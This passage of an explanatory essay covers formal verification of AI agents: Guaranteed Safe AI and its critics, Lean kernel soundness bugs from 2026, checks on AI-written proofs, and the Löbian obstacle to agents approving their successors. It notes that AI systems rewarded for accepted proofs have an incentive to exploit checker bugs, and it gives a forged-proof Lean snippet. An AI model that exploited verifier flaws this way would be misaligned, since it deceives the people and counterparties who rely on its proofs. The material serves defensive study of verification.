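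The most ambitious plan for closing it is Guaranteed Safe AI, which David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2024 in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. It has three components:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect the world
- a safety specification, which describes which of those effects are acceptable
- a verifier, which produces a proof, open to inspection, that the system meets the specification relative to the world model.

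The guarantee can be a probability, and the world model can be a range of models when nobody knows which is right. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) committed £59 million to Safeguarded AI, a programme that Dalrymple designed, to develop the necessary tools. The plan was for AI to help experts write the models and specifications, and for a "gatekeeper" to stop a system from acting without a proof.

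For the buying agent, a small guarantee of this type might look as follows. The agent must pay 80 before delivery for an item worth 100. Experts judge that between 1% and 5% of sellers never ship. If *q* is the true share, the owner's average gain is

100 × (1 − *q*) − 80 = 20 − 100*q*.

The specification requires an average gain of at least 10 per purchase. If 5% of sellers never ship, which is the worst case in the range, the average gain is 15, so the agent meets the specification. A proof assistant can check every step of this argument. But if 25% of sellers never ship, the owner loses an average of 5 per purchase. The proof is still valid, because it only covers rates up to 5%.

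### Whether the world can be modelled well enough

Critics of Guaranteed Safe AI expect this to be the normal case. They think the most anyone will get is a guarantee about a rough approximation of the world, over a short period. They point out that engineers inspect bridges for decades after building them, despite understanding the physics very well and calculating the loads in detail, because steel corrodes and nobody can measure every flaw in it. The harms people fear most from AI involve things much harder to model than a bridge, such as what a new molecule does in the human body or how a population reacts to a stream of persuasive messages.

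Even computer hardware can behave differently from its model. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Proofs* gives the example of Rowhammer, an attack in which a program reads the same rows of memory so often that bits in neighbouring rows flip. A proof about a program assumes that memory keeps its contents, and Rowhammer makes that assumption false. The theorem could account for Rowhammer if it included the physics of the chip, but someone would then have to review a far longer statement.

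Other people are harder to model than bridges because they react to what the agent does. If sellers learn that the agent pays first whenever its model puts the risk at 5% or less, dishonest sellers have a reason to enter the market, so relying on the estimate makes it wrong. Fraudulent sellers also tend to appear in groups, and a model that treats 20 sellers as independent will badly underestimate the chance that one person runs ten of them.

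One answer from supporters of the approach is that an inaccurate model can still support a guarantee, as long as it errs on the safe side. The theorem "the owner loses at most 80 on this purchase" holds whatever the seller does, so it needs no model of sellers. But such caution also rules out useful actions. An agent that may act only when it is certain to gain, whatever the seller does, can never pay before the seller delivers.

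A second answer is to change the world so that less of it needs modelling. If a contract exchanges two digital assets at the same moment, engineers can prove a theorem about a short program instead of guessing what the seller will do. Action gates also reduce what needs modelling. The approach looks most practical in these cases because the payment service, the gate and the contract are all software that engineers can keep simple.

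A third answer is to watch for signs that the model is wrong and stop. The owner could halt all purchases if three of the first 20 sellers fail to ship. If the true failure rate is 5%, this rule raises a false alarm about 7.5% of the time. If the rate is 25%, it halts purchases about 91% of the time, after a loss of at least 240. The rule is worthwhile when each failure costs 80, but it doesn't help when the first failure is already a catastrophe, which is the kind of harm Guaranteed Safe AI is mainly meant to prevent.

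Supporters also point out that sceptics have been wrong before. In 1979, three prominent computer scientists argued against formally verifying programs, but seL4 and CompCert later showed that it could be done. If AI can now write proofs that once took experts years, perhaps it can write the world models too.

Despite the tone of the debate, both sides accept that proofs about the physical world depend on assumptions, since the 2024 proposal defines its guarantees relative to a world model. They disagree on factual questions, including whether cautious models of biology or human behaviour can be both true and precise enough to leave an AI system anything useful to do. They also disagree about how much of the danger passes through points that engineers can control completely, like a payment service, and how much passes through ordinary conversation.

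They also disagree about how much AI will speed up the modelling. AI's record on proofs is weaker evidence for a large speed-up than it seems. Aria could fail 29 times on a lemma and succeed on the thirtieth because a kernel rejected each wrong attempt immediately and at no risk. No kernel can reject a false estimate of how many sellers cheat, so the estimate can be corrected only through experience with sellers, one purchase at a time.

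## Trusting the checker, and agents that rely on their own prover

A kernel's verdict is worth relying on only if the author of a proof can't get it to accept an invalid one. An honest mistake is unlikely to trigger a flaw in the kernel, but an author who wants a proof accepted whether or not it is valid can search for such a flaw.

When the buyer sends the seller a payment program with a proof, the buyer is potentially such an author. Suppose the buyer knows a flaw that yields a proof of `False`, and calls that proof `flaw`. Anything follows from `False`, so the buyer can write:

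```lean
theorem looks_fine : PaysOnDelivery neverPays := flaw.elim
```

The seller's copy of Lean accepts this, the seller ships, and the program keeps the money. DupocBot would be exploitable for the same reason.

An AI system rewarded for accepted proofs has a similar incentive, whatever its owner intended. The Lean Language Reference therefore tells users to treat unreviewed AI-written proofs as possibly malicious. Joachim Breitner, one of Lean's developers, wrote in December, though, that he had not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked (Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*).

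### The kernel bug of July 2026

The Collatz conjecture says that if you start with any positive integer and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you will always reach 1. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof", produced with AI help, that contained no `sorry`. Lean accepted it, although it was invalid.

de Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains how. The bug affected data types defined through a container of themselves, such as a tree whose nodes hold lists of trees. To handle such a type, the kernel builds an auxiliary type in which the container becomes a type of its own. If the container had a parameter that none of its data used, this step dropped the parameter before the kernel had checked it. An author could hide an ill-typed expression there and use it to prove `False`, and from that any theorem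 at all.

Lean's ordinary front end would have rejected the expression, but the exploit used a program that sent the definition straight to the kernel, which Lean allows users to do. De Moura considers proposals to restrict such programs misguided. He thinks the kernel has to reject bad definitions by itself, because an attacker can bypass the front end in other ways, such as by writing Lean's compiled files directly.

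On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of `False` and reported it. Within an hour, the Lean developers pushed a fix that makes the kernel check the arguments it had been dropping.

The false proof also passed nanoda, an independently written checker in Rust. Nanoda had an unrelated bug, which its developers had fixed a week earlier, but Kumar had used an older version. The disproof was built so that the old nanoda accepted the expression that Lean's kernel never inspected. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report of nanoda's bug.

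Lawrence Paulson, who created Isabelle, writes in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) that he knows of no case in which an independent checker caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had let through. He compares storing complete proofs for other programs to recheck to towing a spare car that breaks down along with the first. Isabelle instead relies on a design from the 1970s in which only a small protected part of the program can create theorems, so it doesn't need to store proofs.

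Two days later, de Moura's postmortem partly answered this. Daniel Selsam at OpenAI had run an AI system specialised in cybersecurity that found further mistakes in Lean's kernel, and nanoda caught all of them. This shows that the two programs mostly fail in different places, which a seller needs when the other side is looking for a flaw to exploit. The bugs came from a deliberate search, though, so they don't show that a second checker has ever stopped a false proof in ordinary use.

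### Testing an AI-written proof

In the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard sets out four questions to ask about Lean code, especially code written by AI. His main example is the collection of 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October, 290 of which came with Lean code.

1. **Does the formal statement match the claim?** In about 38 of the 290 cases, the Lean code doesn't even state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never said that it did.
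2. **Does the code compile?** Someone has to run it, in a sandbox, since unknown code could delete files while compiling. Buzzard's own machine ran out of memory on Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, so Anthropic lent him one with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes.
3. **Does the code prove the theorem as stated?** It might contain a gap or rest on an added axiom.
4. **Does it exploit a bug in the official kernel?**

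Buzzard expects the OpenAI code to pass, but nobody had yet run all four tests on much of it.

Lean has tools for the last three questions. Each row of the table assumes the checks above it.

| Check | What it adds | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Compile without errors or warnings | Finds gaps in this proof | Gaps and false axioms in imported files |
| List the axioms | Finds those too | Code that inserts a theorem without the kernel's approval |
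| Replay the stored proofs (`lean4checker`) | Finds such theorems | Corrupted files, or code that changes what the statement means |
| `comparator` | Compares the result with a statement the user wrote separately | Bugs in the official kernel |
| Other kernels | Finds bugs that only one kernel has | Bugs that all of them share |

With `comparator`, the seller would write the theorem about the payment program in one file and receive the buyer's proof in another. The tool builds the proof in a sandbox, then checks outside the sandbox that it proves exactly the seller's statement using only permitted axioms. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) reports that the July bug worked even against `comparator`, so it matters that a settings file shown on Reservoir, Lean's package index, leaves the nanoda check off.

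Some proofs can't go through all these checks. Lean can settle a long calculation by running compiled code and accepting the answer as an axiom. The axiom shows up in the list, but outside checkers can't recheck the calculation because they have no access to Lean's compiler. A seller can refuse such proofs.

*Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes a single command, available since October, that rechecks a project with the official kernel and four others. The command doesn't yet scale to the largest AI-written developments, one of which exceeds 50 million lines, but a proof about a short payment program is far smaller.

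### Checkers with proofs of their own

More kernels make a shared bug less likely. A proof about the kernel can rule out whole classes of bugs.

In 2022, Oskar Abrahamsson, Magnus Myreen and colleagues presented Candle, a verified version of the proof assistant HOL Light. They proved in another proof assistant, HOL4, that every theorem Candle outputs is valid in higher-order logic. The result covers the machine code that runs, because Candle uses CakeML, a programming language with a verified compiler. The hardware remains in the trusted base.

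*Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) describes a complete checker for Lean, written in Lean, that is 20% to 50% slower than the official one. It also gives a formal account of Lean's logic and the first steps of a proof that the checker follows it. The project exposed an error in an earlier proof on paper, and two supposed theorems about Lean's logic went back to being conjectures. The proof didn't yet cover data types like those in the July bug, and Lean4Lean had the bug too because Carneiro had copied the official kernel's treatment of them. Finishing that part of the proof would have exposed the bug. In October, de Moura expected the verification to be complete within months.

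Breitner first tried a checker that would justify each of its steps in a simple form of set theory as it ran, but the extra work made it too slow. The next checker, con-leche, has one proof that covers all its future runs. The proof shows that whatever con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, so it can never accept a proof of `False` unless that set theory is contradictory. Claude models wrote the checker and the proof under Breitner's close supervision. Con-leche checks Mathlib, Lean's 2.5-million-line library of mathematics, in about 100 seconds. When an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November, con-leche was the tool people used to check it.

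Unlike Candle's theorem, con-leche's does not cover the compiled program. Breitner therefore used AI to translate the checker into Rust and proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same algorithm. A false proof would probably get past both checkers only if two unrelated compilers, or their supporting code, had matching bugs.

This is still circular, because Lean's official kernel, which had bugs in July, checked the proof that con-leche is sound. The circularity would do harm only if con-leche had a real flaw and its soundness proof exploited a kernel bug that hides it. That is unlikely, though no theorem rules it out. Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician who believes Lean-checked results, still calls this "basically an appeal to authority" in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026).

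### Why the last assumption stays

Con-leche's theorem assumes that a certain set theory is consistent, and more work won't remove assumptions of this kind. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system that includes basic arithmetic, and whose proofs a computer can check, can't prove its own consistency. Carneiro therefore notes that Lean can't prove anything that would unconditionally imply its own soundness.

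People work around this by assuming a little more. In 2006, John Harrison used HOL Light to prove that its own core logic is consistent without the axiom that an infinite set exists. To prove the full logic consistent, he had to add an axiom that a much larger infinite set exists. For Lean, the extra assumption concerns inaccessible cardinals, which are infinities so large that ordinary set theory cannot prove they exist. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) cites Benjamin Werner's 1997 translations of ordinary set theory into a type theory like Lean's, and of a version of that type theory back into set theory with such cardinals.

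A proof of one's own consistency would be poor evidence anyway. An inconsistent system proves everything, including that it is consistent.

### An agent that wants to approve its successor

The limit becomes awkward for an agent that acts on proofs and may replace itself. Suppose the buyer signs a contract *c* only if it finds a proof, in a system S, of Safe(*c*), which means that *c* never costs the owner more than 100. A faster version of the buyer is available, with the same system and the same rule. The buyer will switch only if S proves that everything the new version signs is safe. As before, □ means "S proves", so the requirement is:

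for every contract *c*, □Safe(*c*) → Safe(*c*).

Take a contract *b* that plainly costs 150, and suppose that S proves the requirement.

1. S proves that Safe(*b*) is false, by working out the cost.
2. S proves □Safe(*b*) → Safe(*b*), which is the requirement applied to *b*.
3. S therefore proves that □Safe(*b*) is false, in other words that S has no proof of Safe(*b*).
4. An inconsistent system would have such a proof, so S has now proved its own consistency.
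5. By Gödel's theorem, S is inconsistent.

So if S is consistent, the buyer can't approve the new version. Löb's theorem, which made FairBots cooperate, extends this problem from *b* to every contract that S can't prove safe, because S proves □Safe(*c*) → Safe(*c*) only if it can also prove Safe(*c*). The buyer could approve its successor only if every possible contract were provably safe, and then the buyer wouldn't need to check contracts.

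Strangely, the buyer already follows the same rule. When it has a proof of Safe(*c*), it concludes that *c* is safe. But it can't endorse the rule in advance for proofs it hasn't seen, so it couldn't even approve leaving itself switched on for another day.

### Tiling agents

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff named this the Löbian obstacle in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). They wanted agents that "tile", so that each one can approve a successor built on the same pattern, indefinitely. In *Vingean Reflection* (2015), Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares explain why the approval has to be general. An agent that could predict every action of a smarter successor would hardly need the successor, so it has to trust the successor's reasoning without seeing the details. (The name refers to the writer Vernor Vinge, who made a similar point about characters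 smarter than their author.)

A buyer can avoid this problem by giving its successor a weaker proof system, but then each new version is weaker than the last. PA+2 adds to PrudentBot's PA+1 the axiom that PA+1 is consistent, PA+3 does the same for PA+2, and so on. A buyer that uses PA+1 can approve one that uses PA. If a contract were unsafe, the overspending would show up after finitely many steps, which PA could verify. A PA proof that the contract was safe would then make PA inconsistent, which PA+1 rules out. A buyer that starts with PA+3 reaches PA after three replacements.

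Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also describe a way to keep the axioms the same, which they call parametric polymorphism. The agent reasons about an unspecified number κ, for example by proving that the next κ purchases are safe. If a successor proves a claim about κ, the agent may conclude only that the claim holds for κ − 1. This is enough if the agent can check the next purchase itself, since that purchase and the κ − 1 after it make κ. Because κ stays unspecified, the successor can use the same axioms and the same argument.

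Too much trust causes a different failure, the procrastination paradox. Suppose the buyer owes the seller 80, and each day it pays unless it can prove that it will pay later. If it fully trusts its future proofs, it can reason today that tomorrow it will either pay or have a correct proof that it will pay later still. Either way, it will pay after today, so it doesn't pay today. It reasons the same way every day and never pays. The flaw affects liveness properties, where delay never produces a visible violation.

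### Reflection in HOL

In *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* (2015), Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar turned part of this theory into working software. Their tool runs in HOL4 and proves statements of the form "if φ is provable, then φ". It combines four ingredients:

- a description of HOL's logic inside HOL4, with a proof that whatever the logic proves is true in every suitable model
- the assumption that a large cardinal exists, an infinite set big enough to hold a model of the whole logic
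- a model built from that set
- for each φ, an automatically generated proof that φ means the same inside the model as outside.

If φ is provable without the large cardinal, it is true in the model, and therefore true. Löb's theorem doesn't block this argument, because the argument is made in a stronger system than the one whose proofs it covers, just as PA+1 is stronger than PA.

Fallenstein and Kumar then assumed an infinite series of such cardinals. That let them implement model polymorphism, a relative of the κ method in which the unspecified quantity is a position in the series. They intended it for verifying systems that can replace themselves, but they built only a tool for reasoning about such systems. Building a self-replacing agent based on it would be a further project. A theorem about a purchase limit would otherwise need much weaker assumptions than these.

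### Weaker forms of trust

If the new buyer has a limited proof budget and only looks for proofs of up to n symbols, its predecessor may only have to trust those proofs, which Gödel's theorem doesn't forbid. Pudlák's polynomial-length consistency proofs could let someone with a large budget approve an agent with a small one, even though both use the same system. Whether an agent could approve a successor with a budget as large as its own is closely related to the open question behind the nine undecided pairings of programs.

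Nik Weaver proposed in 2013 to replace truth with a weaker notion, assertibility. An agent's system can then prove that whatever it proves is assertible, and the agent's rules can allow it to act on assertible claims. The system still can't in general infer that an assertible claim is true, so the owner has to accept the weaker guarantee.

Probabilities allow another kind of self-trust. *Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, describes an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and keeps revising them. It becomes confident that no short proof from its axioms leads to a contradiction, even as the length limit for "short" grows. It also learns to trust its future probabilities. Roughly, if it knows that it will later give a statement a probability of at least 90%, it already gives that statement a probability of about 90% or more. This comes close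 to the trust an agent needs in a successor. But the theorems describe long-run behavior, the algorithm is far too slow to use, and an agent that relies on a 90% probability can still be exploited by a seller who looks for the cases where it is wrong.

### When someone else can vouch for the prover

The obstacle is easy to avoid when an agent has an owner. The owner can approve the buyer's successor instead of the buyer, using stronger assumptions if necessary. One such approval can cover many replacements if they all keep the same checker.

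Many agents don't need that judgement either. An action gate that computes whether 95 ≤ 100 doesn't rely on anyone's proofs while it runs. The obstacle arises only when the successor acts because a proof exists.

A bug in the proof checker is a more likely cause of failure than a contradiction in the underlying axioms. In July 2026 alone, people found several ways to prove `False` through programming mistakes in Lean's kernel, while nobody has found a contradiction in the standard axioms of set theory in about a century. A seller who is worried about a forged proof should check it with a second, up-to-date kernel before worrying about the limits set by Gödel's incompleteness theorems.

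The problem would affect an agent that repeatedly replaced its own prover with nobody outside to judge the new one. Current language-model agents aren't built that way. When one rewrites its own code, it can approve the new version after reading it and running some tests. Löb's theorem doesn't prevent this because the agent doesn't require a proof, but without a proof, its approval doesn't guarantee anything about the new version.
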